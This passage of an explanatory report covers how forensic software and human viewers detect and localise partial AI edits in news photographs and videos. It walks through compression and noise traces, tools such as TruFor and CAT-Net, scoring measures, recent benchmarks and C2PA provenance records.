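2. It suppresses the visible scene to expose faint traces that the camera and later software left behind.
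3. A neural network compares different parts of the image and gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that an alteration is more likely.
4. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns the scores into a mask.

Developers train the network on images for which they already have a mask. Kwon, Nam and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* that the method assumes altered regions have different statistical properties from their surroundings. The tools therefore look for a mismatch within the picture. When Dou and colleagues tested localizers on kinds of manipulation absent from the training data, the tools mostly missed the altered pixels and raised few false alarms. An empty mask is therefore weak evidence that a picture is genuine.

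Compression leaves a trace that can be worked out by hand. JPEG, the usual photo format, divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from coarse to fine. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed number, called the step, and rounds the result. Saving the file again at another quality repeats this with a different step. In an example from Kwon and colleagues, an image is saved at quality 70 and then at quality 90, and the step for one of the patterns is 7 the first time and 2 the second.

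After the first save, the strength of that pattern can only be a multiple of 7. Dividing 0, 7, 14 and 21 by 2 gives 0, 3.5, 7 and 10.5, which round to 0, 3 or 4, 7, and 10 or 11. The values 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 never occur, so a chart of all the values in the picture has regular gaps. A region pasted in before the second save usually has no such gaps. It may have gone through JPEG compression too, but its old grid of blocks could sit in any of 64 positions relative to the new grid, and only one lines up.

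CAT-Net, built by Kwon and colleagues, has one branch that processes these compression values and another that processes the visible pixels. It combines the two to score each pixel. The researchers first trained the compression branch on about a million images that had been saved either once or twice. CAT-Net then did far better than ten other tools on a set of forgeries whose makers had tried to leave no traces. It found little in another set, where the original photographs had never been compressed and so had no earlier trace to disturb. *PhotoHolmes* (2024), a software library of forensic tools, includes a simpler method called Zero, which finds the main grid of blocks in an image and looks for places where the grid shifts or disappears.

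### TruFor, from picture to verdict

Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave traces in its pictures, and the camera's software adds further patterns when it fills in colours and adjusts the picture. *TruFor*, a tool built by Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), combines such traces with the visible content of the picture.

TruFor starts by turning the picture into a fingerprint of the same size, called Noiseprint++, which removes most of the scene and keeps traces of the camera and later processing. The network that makes the fingerprint needed no fakes for training, only 24,757 genuine photographs taken with 1,475 camera models. A program put these photographs through random combinations of resizing, compression and changes in brightness or contrast, drawn from 512 possibilities, and cut out patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The network had to produce similar fingerprints for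 patches that shared a camera model, a position in the frame and a processing history, and different fingerprints if any of these differed. Material moved within a photograph, or brought in from another one, should therefore stand out.

A second network takes in both the picture and the fingerprint and produces two maps. The anomaly map gives each pixel a score, *a*, for how unusual it is. But parts of a genuine photograph can be unusual too, so the confidence map estimates how far to trust the anomaly score at each pixel. To train it, the researchers set *g* to 1 for an altered pixel and 0 for an untouched one, and used this target:

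*target confidence = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a)*

An altered pixel with an anomaly score of 0.9 has a target confidence of 0.9, while an untouched pixel with the same score has a target of only 0.1. From these targets, the network gradually learns what false alarms look like.

The software then reduces the maps to a single number for the whole image, the integrity score. It calculates the average, maximum, minimum and mean square of the anomaly map, giving more weight to pixels with high confidence. In the average, a suspicious area with a confidence of 0.1 counts a ninth as much as an equally large one with a confidence of 0.9. The software calculates the same four statistics for the confidence map, and a small classifier turns the eight numbers into the score. A threshold of 0.5 separates genuine images from manipulated ones.

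Guillaro and colleagues intended users to check the integrity score first and open the anomaly map only if the score indicates a forgery. On a genuine photograph, the map shows random irregularities that the user should ignore. A colourful heatmap is therefore poor evidence by itself, and this applies to the heatmaps that people used against authentic photographs of the strike on a Tehran square. The researchers also acknowledge that TruFor can't detect fully generated images, which have no genuine part for the rest to differ from.

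### Visible content and written explanations

Other tools rely more on what the picture shows. According to *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (Zhuang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ObjectFormer checks whether objects and small patches of the image are consistent with each other, and IML-ViT uses visual features at high resolution. The networks learned whatever features helped to reproduce the masks in the training data, rather than measuring a trace, such as compression, that their developers had specified.

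Those features can be the wrong ones. In *TGIF2*, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) trained TruFor further on pictures in which a model had replaced whole objects. They then tested it on a picture with a tennis racket, where the model had regenerated a random rectangle in the background and noticeably changed a sign. TruFor marked the racket and missed the sign. It had apparently learned to look for prominent objects, because those were the parts that had changed in its training pictures. This bias could matter for embellished news pictures, where an editor may prefer to change something small in the background.

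SIDA and ForgeryTalker are multimodal models trained to explain their findings in words as well as produce a mask. A fact-checker can verify a sentence about a misplaced shadow by looking at the picture, but can't verify a noise pattern that way. However, a model can write a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it produced the mask, so the explanation is best treated as a lead.

### Scoring a mask

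Researchers score a tool by comparing its mask with a reference mask, which is supposed to show the pixels that really changed. The most common measure is intersection over union, or IoU, the overlap of the two masks divided by their combined area. F1 uses the same counts but gives the overlap double weight. If "correct" stands for the altered pixels that the tool marked, the formulas are:

*IoU = correct ÷ (correct + false alarms + missed)*

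*F1 = (2 × correct) ÷ (2 × correct + false alarms + missed)*

Suppose someone altered 20,000 pixels in a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel image, and a tool marks 30,000 pixels, 12,000 of them correctly. The tool has wrongly marked 18,000 pixels and missed 8,000 altered ones. Its IoU is 12,000 divided by 38,000, or 0.32, and its F1 is 24,000 divided by 50,000, or 0.48.

The tool has still classified 97.4% of the pixels correctly, because it left 962,000 untouched pixels unmarked. A tool that marked nothing would get 98%, with an IoU of 0. Kwon and colleagues warn against relying on pixel accuracy for this reason. ObjectFormer averaged 94% accuracy but an IoU of only 0.60 on the edited pictures that Wu and colleagues collected.

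Some papers report a higher F1 by choosing, for each image, the threshold that gives the best match to the reference mask. Guillaro and colleagues report that TruFor averages 0.785 with the best threshold for each image and 0.696 with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Only the lower figure is relevant to an investigator, who has no reference mask.

Both measures weight all pixels equally. A tool that marked the missing head in the Pretti still but not the object in his hand could score well, even though people were arguing about the object.

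### What sharing does to the traces

By the time a picture reaches a fact-checker, social networks have usually shrunk and recompressed it, or users have taken screenshots of it. Each step affects the whole image and can make the altered region harder for software to distinguish from its surroundings.

Another JPEG save rounds all the compression values again, which can fill in or rearrange the gaps that CAT-Net detects. Kwon and colleagues tested this with one extra save at various quality levels, and CAT-Net still had the best F1 score in 16 of 24 settings. Resizing causes a different problem because the old blocks no longer measure 8 by 8 pixels and each new pixel may combine several old ones.

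Guillaro and colleagues ran TruFor on 1,000 locally edited images using only the fingerprint, only the visible picture, and both. They then repeated the test on resized and recompressed copies to measure how much this processing damaged each cue. The table gives F1 scores at the best threshold.

| What the network receives | Unprocessed | Resized | Resized and recompressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fingerprint only | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
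| Visible picture only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The fingerprint still works well after resizing, which its training included, but loses much of its value when the image is then compressed. At that point, the visible picture alone works almost as well as the picture and fingerprint together. TruFor therefore still works on badly degraded files, but mostly by using the visible picture, the same kind of evidence that led the retrained version to the tennis racket.

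Uploading pictures to Facebook or WhatsApp lowered F1 scores more on some image sets than on others. On DSO-1, a set of photographs into which forgers had inserted people, TruFor's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.69 after Facebook and 0.47 after WhatsApp, while CAT-Net's fell from 0.58 to 0.31 and 0.25. On another set, CASIA, TruFor's F1 hardly changed, falling from 0.74 to 0.72 after Facebook and 0.71 after WhatsApp.

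The damage from a screenshot probably depends on its scale. If the picture appears at its original size and the device saves the screenshot without loss, the pixels keep the marks of their earlier compression, although the stored compression data is gone. Kwon and colleagues found such marks in DSO-1, whose forgeries were made from JPEG photographs but are not JPEG files themselves. Usually, though, a phone shrinks the picture to fit the screen, and the user then posts the screenshot on a platform that compresses it. This probably does at least as much damage as the resizing and recompression in the table.

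AI upscaling can be worse because it replaces fine detail throughout the picture. Mareen and colleagues found that upscaling significantly weakened forensic traces. Someone who sharpens a picture in good faith, as people did with the Minneapolis footage, could therefore make an earlier alteration harder to find.

### When an editor redraws the whole picture

Instruction-based editors cause a deeper problem because many of them produce a new version of the whole scene. Inpainting tools can do so too, because even if the model changes only the content under the mask, the network that turns its output into pixels redraws the whole picture. Some programs, including Adobe's, then paste the new region back into the original photograph, so the pixels outside it don't change. Others keep the redrawn picture. Mareen and colleagues show an example in which a model that added skis to a photograph also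 slightly changed a person's teeth, beard and sunglasses, which were outside the mask.

They tested existing localizers on both kinds of output. When the program had pasted the altered region back into the original photo, CAT-Net had an average F1 of 0.89 and TruFor 0.75. When it had kept the whole redrawn picture, the scores fell to 0.02 and 0.14, because no original pixels remained for the altered region to differ from. Redrawing had removed the camera's compression history and sensor noise from the whole picture and left the model's own traces instead, even in areas whose content had not changed.

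Part of the problem was outdated training. *TGIF* (2024), which presented the first version of the dataset, notes that developers had not trained the existing methods on such pictures. After Mareen and colleagues retrained TruFor on redrawn pictures, its average F1 rose to about 0.75, so software can evidently still tell altered content from merely redrawn content. But versions trained on one image generator's output did much worse on the output of others, and a fact-checker rarely knows which generator was used.

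Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use a newer cue called reconstruction error in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*. Their program passes a picture through the compressing and expanding networks of an image generator, then subtracts the result from the input. Generated content has already been through a similar process, so its error is often smaller or more regular than that of camera pixels. The method does not need the unaltered original, but it identifies the pixels a generator produced, which may cover much more than the part whose meaning changed. In the sharpened picture of the US pilot in Kuwait, a correct map of generated pixels might cover the entire frame, and so would not separate the invented facial detail from the real encounter.

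Whether a tool has located the altered region correctly depends on how that region is defined. If it includes every pixel whose value changed, it covers nearly all of a redrawn picture. In *SIGMA*, Zhuang and colleagues instead count a pixel as edited if the identity, material, colour or role in the scene of whatever it shows has meaningfully changed. This definition is closer to what a news editor needs, and to the idea of an added element. However, it requires a judgement about how much change is meaningful, and it suits upscaling poorly, because thousands of tiny inventions may add up to a new face without any object being replaced.

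### Reference masks

Scoring a localizer requires reference masks that fit the chosen definition of an altered region. With inpainting, the user's mask is available, but it marks where the user wanted a change, and the model may have altered a larger or smaller area. With instruction-based editing, there is usually no mask, so researchers have to estimate one.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to identify the object each instruction referred to and a segmentation model to outline it. They also filtered out edits that seemed to disturb the background. The resulting reference mask still shows where the named object is, without measuring what changed. If an editor adds a man and his shadow, the shadow may fall outside the mask, and a tool that correctly marks it will lose points.

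SIGMA, a program that shares its name with the paper describing it, compares the original and edited pictures using the outputs of a vision network that responds to objects and textures. Slight redrawing affects these outputs less than it affects individual pixels. SIGMA also uses the editing instruction, looking in the edited picture for anything the user asked to add and in the original for anything the user asked to remove. The instruction helps separate edits from noise, which a comparison alone struggles to do, and the comparison helps show whether the editor obeyed the instruction. The vision network processes each picture as a grid of 37 by 37 patches. In a photograph 2,000 pixels wide, each patch is about 54 pixels wide, so a change as small as the wedding band in the Pretti image might not register.

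On five datasets that already had masks, SIGMA's estimated masks reached an average IoU of 0.84, and 0.65 on the hardest dataset. These errors limit how well later scores against estimated masks can measure a tool's accuracy. If an estimated mask has an IoU of 0.65 with the true region, a tool that found the true region exactly would score only 0.65 against that mask, while a tool that made the same mistakes as SIGMA could score higher.

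People can partly check these estimates. For PAPE, a benchmark that uses SIGMA's masks, Zhuang and colleagues asked three experts to rate how well the masks matched the visible edits in 500 pairs of pictures. The masks averaged about 4.6 out of 5, and roughly nine in ten scored at least 4. The researchers also repeated their main comparison with masks made by subtracting pixels and got similar results. These checks make it unlikely that bad masks produced the overall pattern, but the experts could only judge changes they could see.

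Researchers disagree about whether such masks are good enough for training. Lee and colleagues argue that training on them misleads a network, because everything outside the mask is labelled real even when the generator has left traces there. In one of their examples, a tool trained on masks marked only an object-shaped area of a fully synthetic picture. Their own system learns from a single label for each picture, real or fake. It outperformed all the mask-trained tools they tested when the test included both fully synthetic and edited images.

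*SIGMA* reports contrary evidence. After training on pictures that the program had labelled automatically, four older detectors improved their F1 scores by an average of 21 points on a 100-point scale. But the comparison was with their public versions, which were trained before most of these editors existed. The gain shows that imperfect masks of recent edits are better for training than good masks of outdated ones, but not whether a network would learn more without any masks.

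## How well software and people find partial edits

The first premise is that a change to part of a genuine recording is harder to spot than a wholly generated file. Researchers have tested software on hundreds of thousands of edited pictures, and people on far fewer. Most of the pictures show everyday objects and scenes rather than news events. The same program can look almost useless in one study and fairly good in another, because its results depend heavily on the edits its developers trained it on.

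### Plausible and absurd edits

An embellishment usually adds something that could have been there, such as more smoke over a bombed city or tears on the face of a woman under arrest. Zhuang and colleagues built PAPE (Plausible–Anomalous Paired Edits) to measure whether localizers do worse on such edits than on absurd ones. Each item is a triplet of a genuine photograph and two edited versions in which software has replaced the same object, once with something that suits the scene and once with something that doesn't. A dining chair might become a different chair in one version and a traffic barrier in the other.

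To make the pairs, a vision-language model picked an object in each photograph and wrote both instructions, in English and in Chinese. The absurd edit was one of six kinds of oddity, such as a cat with an extra head or a hand passing through a solid handle. Four instruction-based editors then carried out both instructions with the same settings. SIGMA, the mask-estimating program, produced a mask for each result, and the researchers kept a pair only if its two masks had an IoU of at least 0.5. This left 47,747 triplets from 6,500 photographs. The two edited pictures in a triplet share a source, a target and an editor, so if a tool locates one edit better than the other, the reason is probably what the new object looks like.

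The researchers ran nine public localizers on the edited pictures, without giving them the originals or the instructions. The photographs came from three standard collections. For each localizer and collection, the researchers compared average IoU on plausible edits with average IoU on absurd ones. The plausible average was lower in 26 of the 27 comparisons. The exception was CAT-Net on one collection, where it found almost nothing in either case, averaging 0.054 on plausible edits and 0.051 on absurd ones.

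Zhuang and colleagues express the difference as a relative gap:

*relative gap = (IoU on absurd edits − IoU on plausible edits) ÷ IoU on absurd edits*

In the main example, ObjectFormer scored 0.876 on the absurd version of a picture and 0.446 on the plausible one, which is 49% lower. The average drop was much smaller. Across the COCO collection, ObjectFormer averaged 0.221 on absurd edits and 0.186 on plausible ones, a drop of 16%. Among the 26 comparisons, the drops ranged from about 3% to 42%, and the largest was for a tool that scored below 0.05 on both kinds of edit.

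The low scores are a bigger problem than the gap between plausible and absurd edits. The best average IoU on plausible edits was 0.273, from a localizer called FMAE. It averaged 0.288 on the matching absurd edits, so closing the gap would have raised the best score by only 0.015. A tool that marks an area the same size as the altered region and gets an IoU of 0.273 has missed about 57% of that region. TextIn, a commercial checking service, also scored low on a sample of 500 pairs, with 0.072 on plausible edits and 0.122 on absurd ones.

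Absurd edits might be easier to find simply because they change more of the picture. To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only pairs with nearly equal changes in pixel values, and the plausible edits still scored lower in 25 of 27 cases. With pairs of nearly equal area, the count was again 26. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because all nine tools were tested on the same pictures and the 27 comparisons are therefore not independent.

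Better evidence comes from cases where the editor failed to follow the absurd instruction. The three experts who rated PAPE's masks also checked whether the intended oddity was visible, and in 128 of 500 pairs it was not. All nine localizers did worse on the plausible version in the 372 pairs where the oddity was visible, but only three did in the other 128. In those 128, ObjectFormer scored higher on average on the plausible edits. The tools therefore seem to respond to how strange the result looks, since the instruction alone made little difference.

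Unedited photographs can also mislead the tools if they look strange. The researchers collected 500 genuine photographs that look odd because of perspective or partly hidden objects. On average, the tools wrongly marked between 0.4% and 12% of the picture, depending on the tool, and at least one tool marked something in every photograph. News photographs of riots and bombings can also contain many unusual shapes, though PAPE doesn't test them.

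This weakness matters to fact-checkers, who hardly need software to spot an implausible object, such as a traffic barrier at a dinner table. But PAPE has limits as a guide to news pictures. Its masks are model estimates, although the experts mostly approved of them. It covers only replacements, whereas the edit to the Armstrong picture added tears to a face. It is also only a test set, so the researchers used the localizers as published, and most of them are older than the four editors.

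### What training on recent edits changes

Localizers do much better when developers train them on the kind of edit they will face. Wu and colleagues did this with LocateEdit-Bench, a collection of 231,000 pictures from four instruction-based editors. The edits add an object, swap one for another or change its appearance, and a vision-language model had discarded instructions to add anything that would look out of place. After training on examples from all four editors, eight systems reached average IoUs between 0.60 and 0.77. ObjectFormer scored lowest, but its 0.60 was still far above its averages of 0.15 to 0.19 on PAPE's plausible edits.

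The two studies used different pictures and ways of making masks, so training may not account for the whole improvement. The best system in LocateEdit-Bench was SegFormer, a general program for outlining objects, with no special forensic features. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a localizer needs to understand a scene's content. But their reference masks also outline whole objects, so a system could score well partly by learning which objects people tend to edit, much as the retrained TruFor marked the tennis racket.

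When Wu and colleagues trained the systems on one editor's output and tested them on the rest, most lost accuracy, and pictures from an editor called BAGEL were consistently the hardest. JPEG compression also reduced SegFormer's average score from 0.77 to 0.72, and blurring reduced that of PSCC-Net, another localizer, from 0.62 to 0.43.

*Impostor* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents 100,000 edited pictures, some with as many as nine altered regions. An automated agent planned the edits, had one of seven image models carry them out, inspected the results and tried again if something looked wrong. Two people then examined each picture, and the researchers kept it only if both thought it looked like a natural photograph and agreed that the mask matched the change.

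Four existing localizers averaged IoUs of only 0.06 to 0.18 on this set. Training on Impostor improved two of them, MVSS-Net from 0.07 to 0.50 and NFA-ViT from 0.18 to 0.68. The best score, 0.79, came from Li and colleagues' own new system. On BR-Gen, an outside collection whose edits include skies and other backgrounds, the systems trained on Impostor scored only 0.13 to 0.33.

The human check, which removed about 16% of the pictures that the agent had approved, affected some software more than others. NFA-ViT, before any training on the new set, averaged 0.20 without the check and 0.18 with it. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that judged whether each picture was fake, caught 26% of the edited pictures without the check and 20% with it. Gemini probably relied more on the kind of visible flaws that the two reviewers were looking for. If so, asking a chatbot whether a photograph is real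 partly repeats what a careful viewer has already checked.

Localizers miss other kinds of edits besides AI edits. GIFTBench, a set of 115,013 altered pictures by Dou and colleagues, includes older techniques such as splicing, which pastes in part of another photograph. SparseViT, one of the better existing localizers, had an F1 of 0.64 on splices, 0.23 on AI edits and 0.25 on pictures from which separate removal tools had erased something. The highest F1 of any existing localizer on AI edits was 0.30.

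GIFTBench also shows that the benefit of training can be narrow. A localizer called Mesorch reached an F1 of 0.87 on AI edits after training on other AI edits, but scored 0.25 on removals. Training on the entire mixed collection worked better, raising TruFor's average across twelve outside datasets from 0.42 to 0.56, although its score fell on some of them. SparseViT's F1 fell from 0.91 on single edits to 0.79 when the researchers combined edits in one picture. This drop is relevant to images like the sharpened Pretti still, which has several changes.

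### Detecting an edit without locating it

*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 17 detectors can tell whether a picture contains any AI-generated content, which may be all a newsroom wants to know at first. The test used two sets of recent fakes. One set contains pictures that image generators made entirely from text. The other contains real photographs in which software has removed or replaced an object, and some in which it has regenerated a random rectangle covering 30% of the frame.

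The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of genuine pictures a detector labels genuine and the share of fakes it labels fake. A detector that labelled every picture genuine would score 50%, the same as guessing. The researchers first tested the detectors as published, then retrained 14 of them on genuine photographs and on pictures generated entirely by Qwen-Image, a recent model. The table gives six examples.

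| Detector | Whole fakes, as published | Partial edits, as published | Whole fakes, retrained | Partial edits, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPD | 79.8% | 63.4% | 96.0% | 63.2% |
| DINO-Det | 76.5% | 58.2% | 92.6% | 58.8% |
| NPR | 67.5% | 54.4% | 89.0% | 61.0% |
| LTD | 56.0% | 53.3% | 92.8% | 60.6% |
| B-Free | 52.7% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 62.2% |
| UniFD | 49.8% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 53.0% |

As published, ten of the 17 detectors did worse on partial edits than on whole fakes, and the other seven did at least as well. PROBE had the best result on partial edits, 70.8%, and scored 70.6% on whole fakes. Several of the seven were close to guessing on both sets, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and their results don't show that partial edits were easy to detect.

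After retraining, all 14 detectors did worse on partial edits than on whole fakes. Eight exceeded 80% on whole fakes, but none got above 63.2% on partial edits. This is the clearest support for the first premise in any of the software tests. Developers can apparently catch up with new image generators by adding their output to the training data, but this hardly helps detectors find genuine photographs with a generated part. A fairer test would also have included partial edits in the training data, and the localizer results suggest that this would have narrowed the gap.

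Results also varied a great deal with the tool used to make the edit. On photographs edited with FLUX-Fill, an inpainting model, 15 of the 17 published detectors scored within five points of guessing. But one of those 15, ForgeLens, reached 93% on edits made with OpenAI's GPT-Image 2.

### The size of the edit

A small alteration leaves little for a whole-image detector to find. In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained three detectors only on genuine and wholly generated pictures, then tested them on about 337,000 inpainted pictures and 31,000 genuine ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine picture. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

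When the altered region covered less than 5% of the picture, all three detectors performed close to chance. They did much better above 20%. The best one needed an altered region of about 65% to perform as well as it did on whole fakes, and the second best needed more than 80%. A face measuring 200 by 200 pixels in a 1,600-by-1,000 photograph covers 2.5% of it, so replacing the entire face, let alone adding a few tears, would fall below the 5% level.

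Size was probably not the only cause, because the small edits in this test came mostly from newer software. The altered regions averaged 5.5% of the frame in pictures from Adobe Firefly and three Flux models, and 56% in pictures from several older models. The detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.49 on the Firefly and Flux pictures, slightly worse than guessing. Pandolfini and colleagues mention the imbalance, but their overall size curve does not correct for it. A better test would have each model make the same edits at several sizes.

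Detectors also use traces outside the altered region, because many inpainting programs redraw the whole picture and leave faint marks everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) tests detectors without those marks by restoring the original pixels outside the edit. Two networks trained on ordinary inpainted pictures were more than 97% accurate on pictures of the same kind. The best network with that training was only 60% accurate on the restored versions, which still contained the generated content.

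Redrawing the whole picture helps whole-image detectors, because it spreads traces of AI across the frame, but it makes edits harder for localizers to find. In tests by Mareen and colleagues, localizers failed when a program had kept the redrawn picture. A fact-checker who suspects a partial edit therefore has reason to run both kinds of tool, and the two may disagree. If the detector flags a picture but the localizer marks no edited area, software may have redrawn the whole picture, perhaps only to sharpen it.

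### Partial fakes in video

Brison and colleagues compared whole and partial fakes in FakePartsBench, a set of about 25,000 fake clips and 16,000 real ones. The partial fakes include swapped faces, erased objects, scenery added beyond the original frame, generated frames between two real ones, and recoloured animals. The table shows the average probability each detector gave that a clip was fake. The bottom row gives the share of clips that people called fake.

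| | Whole fakes | Partial fakes | Genuine clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDet | 34.4% | 14.4% | 15.5% |
| DeMamba | 38.0% | 17.3% | 19.1% |
| NPR | 56.0% | 10.8% | 3.8% |
| UnivFD | 7.5% | 19.5% | 5.2% |
| FatFormer | 16.4% | 29.4% | 0.8% |
| C2P-CLIP | 16.0% | 40.8% | 0.4% |
| People | 76.6% | 70.0% | 24.2% |

In this test, partial fakes were not always harder for software to detect than whole ones. AIGVDet, DeMamba and NPR did worse on partial fakes, while UnivFD, FatFormer and C2P-CLIP did better. AIGVDet and DeMamba gave partial fakes slightly lower scores than genuine clips, so their scores would not have helped to identify the fakes. CNNDetection gave almost every clip a score near zero.

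Brison and colleagues think the difference comes from what the tools look for. The three that did better on partial fakes use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so they respond more to a scene's content. The others rely more on fine pixel patterns. But face swaps explain much of the advantage for two of the three. C2P-CLIP gave the swaps an average score of 100%. Without the swaps, its average for partial fakes would be about 23%, and FatFormer's would be about 20%, not far above its 16% for whole fakes.

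Shrinking the frames probably hurt detection too. Five of the seven detectors examine each frame separately at 224 by 224 pixels. Many of the clips measure 1,280 by 720, so when the researchers squeezed the full frame to fit, an erased object 100 pixels wide would have left a patch less than 18 pixels wide. They also tried cropping the frame to keep its proportions, which can cut off an altered part near the edge.

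The set is less informative about short false passages in long genuine recordings, which is how someone might embellish footage of a protest. Its clips with generated frames keep the first and last frames of a real video and add 21 new ones between them, so nearly everything the viewer sees is generated. If someone instead altered two seconds of a one-minute video with 30 frames a second, only 60 of its 1,800 frames would be false. If a detector scored those frames at 0.9 and the rest at 0.1, the average for the video would be 0.13, which looks genuine. Raising an alarm over any single suspicious frame would catch the edit but also cause false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged one genuine frame in a hundred would wrongly flag about 17 frames in this video, and would flag others in videos that nobody had altered.

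Other benchmarks cover changes that these clips leave out. ActivityForensics covers genuine videos in which an editor has changed what someone does. PartialEdit, from 2025, covers speech in which neural editing software has replaced some of the words. It found that, as in the picture studies, detection depended on training. Detectors trained on PartialSpoof, an older collection of partly faked speech, failed on the newer edits. In a recorded order or confession, one replaced word could matter even though almost all the sound is genuine.

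### What people notice

People had trouble detecting edited photographs before generative AI. In 2017, the psychologists Sophie Nightingale, Kimberley Wade and Derrick Watson showed people original and manipulated photographs of real-world scenes. Participants had limited ability to tell the two apart, and even when they recognised that a photograph had been manipulated, they often couldn't locate the change. They did better when the manipulation had changed the pixels more, which resembles the effect of edit size on software.

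In the FakeParts study, 80 people each judged 20 short video clips as real or fake and gave a reason. About half of the roughly 1,600 judgements concerned genuine clips. Participants were correct about 75% of the time, more often than any of the detectors. They flagged 76.6% of whole fakes and 70.0% of partial ones, and wrongly flagged 24.2% of genuine clips.

The difference between whole and partial fakes is only 6.6 percentage points. Brison and colleagues report a drop of over 30% in their abstract and over 40% in their introduction, but their table of results supports neither figure. The 6.6-point difference is itself uncertain. If people made about 400 judgements of each kind of fake, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to six points. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, since each person made several judgements.

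The average for partial fakes also combines very different tasks. People flagged 98.3% of clips with recoloured animals, but only 61.2% of face swaps and 58.8% of clips from which software had erased an object. Without the recoloured animals, the average for partial fakes falls to about 65%. Erasing an object is the closest of these edits to embellishing a news video, and the gap between those clips and whole fakes is about 18 points. Each category had few judgements, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study, but detection seems to depend more on the type of partial fake than the overall average implies.

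Impostor provides a rougher measure for photographs. Its reviewers accepted about 84% of the edited pictures that reached them, even though they were looking for flaws, and some of the rejections were for poorly fitting masks. But an automated system had already discarded the worst attempts. The study also doesn't report how often the reviewers rejected genuine photographs, so the 84% could partly reflect a tendency to accept any picture.

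That missing rate matters because genuine recordings usually far outnumber fakes. Suppose that 1,000 clips of a protest are circulating and 50 of them are partial fakes. At the rates in the FakeParts study, viewers would judge them as follows:

| | Called fake | Called genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial fakes | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Genuine clips | 230 | 720 | 950 |
| Total | 265 | 735 | 1,000 |

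Viewers would catch 35 of the 50 fakes but also call 230 genuine clips fake, which can harm the people who filmed them. Only 13% of the clips they flagged would be fake. If all 50 fakes had been whole fabrications, viewers would have caught about 38, only three more, and still made the same 230 false accusations.

Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching a few more fakes. If viewers still caught 35 fakes but wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine clips, they would flag about 48 genuine clips, and around 42% of all their flags would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to software, so a detector's accuracy on a test with equal numbers of real and fake pictures is a poor guide to how far a newsroom should trust its alarms.

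The example probably exaggerates how suspicious people are in everyday life. Participants knew they were looking for fakes, and about half of what they saw was fake. Someone scrolling through a feed may question fewer clips, which would mean fewer false accusations and more missed fakes. Participants also had to judge each clip by itself, while a fact-checker can search for an earlier copy or another angle, which is how Misbar identified the Hamadan still and how others established what Pretti was holding.

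## How provenance records and watermarks treat a partly altered file

A provenance record stores a file's history as it happens, whereas detection software tries to work out that history later from the pixels. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The public name for its records is Content Credentials. A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a simpler tool that hides a signal in the picture itself. A viewer can learn from these systems that someone altered a file, but not whether the alteration matters.

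### What a C2PA record contains

The technical specification from C2PA (2026) describes a record built from short statements called assertions. An assertion might name the camera, give the time or describe an edit. The camera or editing program lists the assertions in a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

The signer creates the signature with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that private key and that nobody has changed the claim since. A certificate links the public key to the signer, which is usually a device or program rather than a person. C2PA keeps a list of the organizations it trusts to issue certificates.

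Each standard manifest must also contain a hash, which ties it to one file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single pixel produces a different number. The camera calculates the hash when it signs the picture, and checking software calculates it again later. If the two numbers differ, the file has changed. The manifest usually sits inside the picture file, so the calculation has to skip the manifest's bytes. It can skip other parts of the file too, which causes problems described below.

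An edit changes the hash, so an editing program that supports the standard adds a second manifest for the new version. The program keeps the camera's manifest as history and links to the earlier picture as the "parent" of the new one. Only the latest manifest matches the current pixels. In an example from C2PA's guidance for developers, a newspaper crops a signed photograph, and the new manifest lists the crop and points back to the photographer's original.

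### A fire added to a protest

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a peaceful protest with a camera that signs its files. The picture measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. Someone then uses AI to add a fire in the street:

1. The camera writes a manifest with a "created" action, a small thumbnail of the picture and the hash, then signs it.
2. The user opens the picture in an editing program, which starts a new manifest with an "opened" action that points to the camera's version.
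3. The user marks an area and asks for a fire. The program adds an "edited" action to the manifest.
4. When the user exports the picture, the program calculates a new hash, signs the new claim and stores both manifests in the file.

C2PA's July 2026 white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, gives the format for the third step. In this example, the "edited" action would contain roughly the following.

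| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| action | c2pa.edited | The program changed the picture |
| when | 2026-11-02, 18:05 | Time of the edit |
| softwareAgent | Name and version of the program | The tool that made the edit |
| digitalSourceType | compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Existing material that someone combined with AI content or enhanced with AI |
| changes: origin | x = 2,400, y = 900 | Top left corner of the edited area |
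| changes: size | 600 × 800 pixels | Width and height of the area |
| changes: description | "Fire added in street" | Optional text supplied by the signer |

The rectangle covers 480,000 of the 12 million pixels, or 4% of the picture. The whole-image detectors that Pandolfini and colleagues tested performed close to chance on edits of that size, but a provenance record can include an edit of any size. A checking site could outline the fire and show the camera's thumbnail beside the finished picture, so a viewer would see that the street had not been burning. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends displaying the edited area and, where possible, thumbnails of the earlier material.

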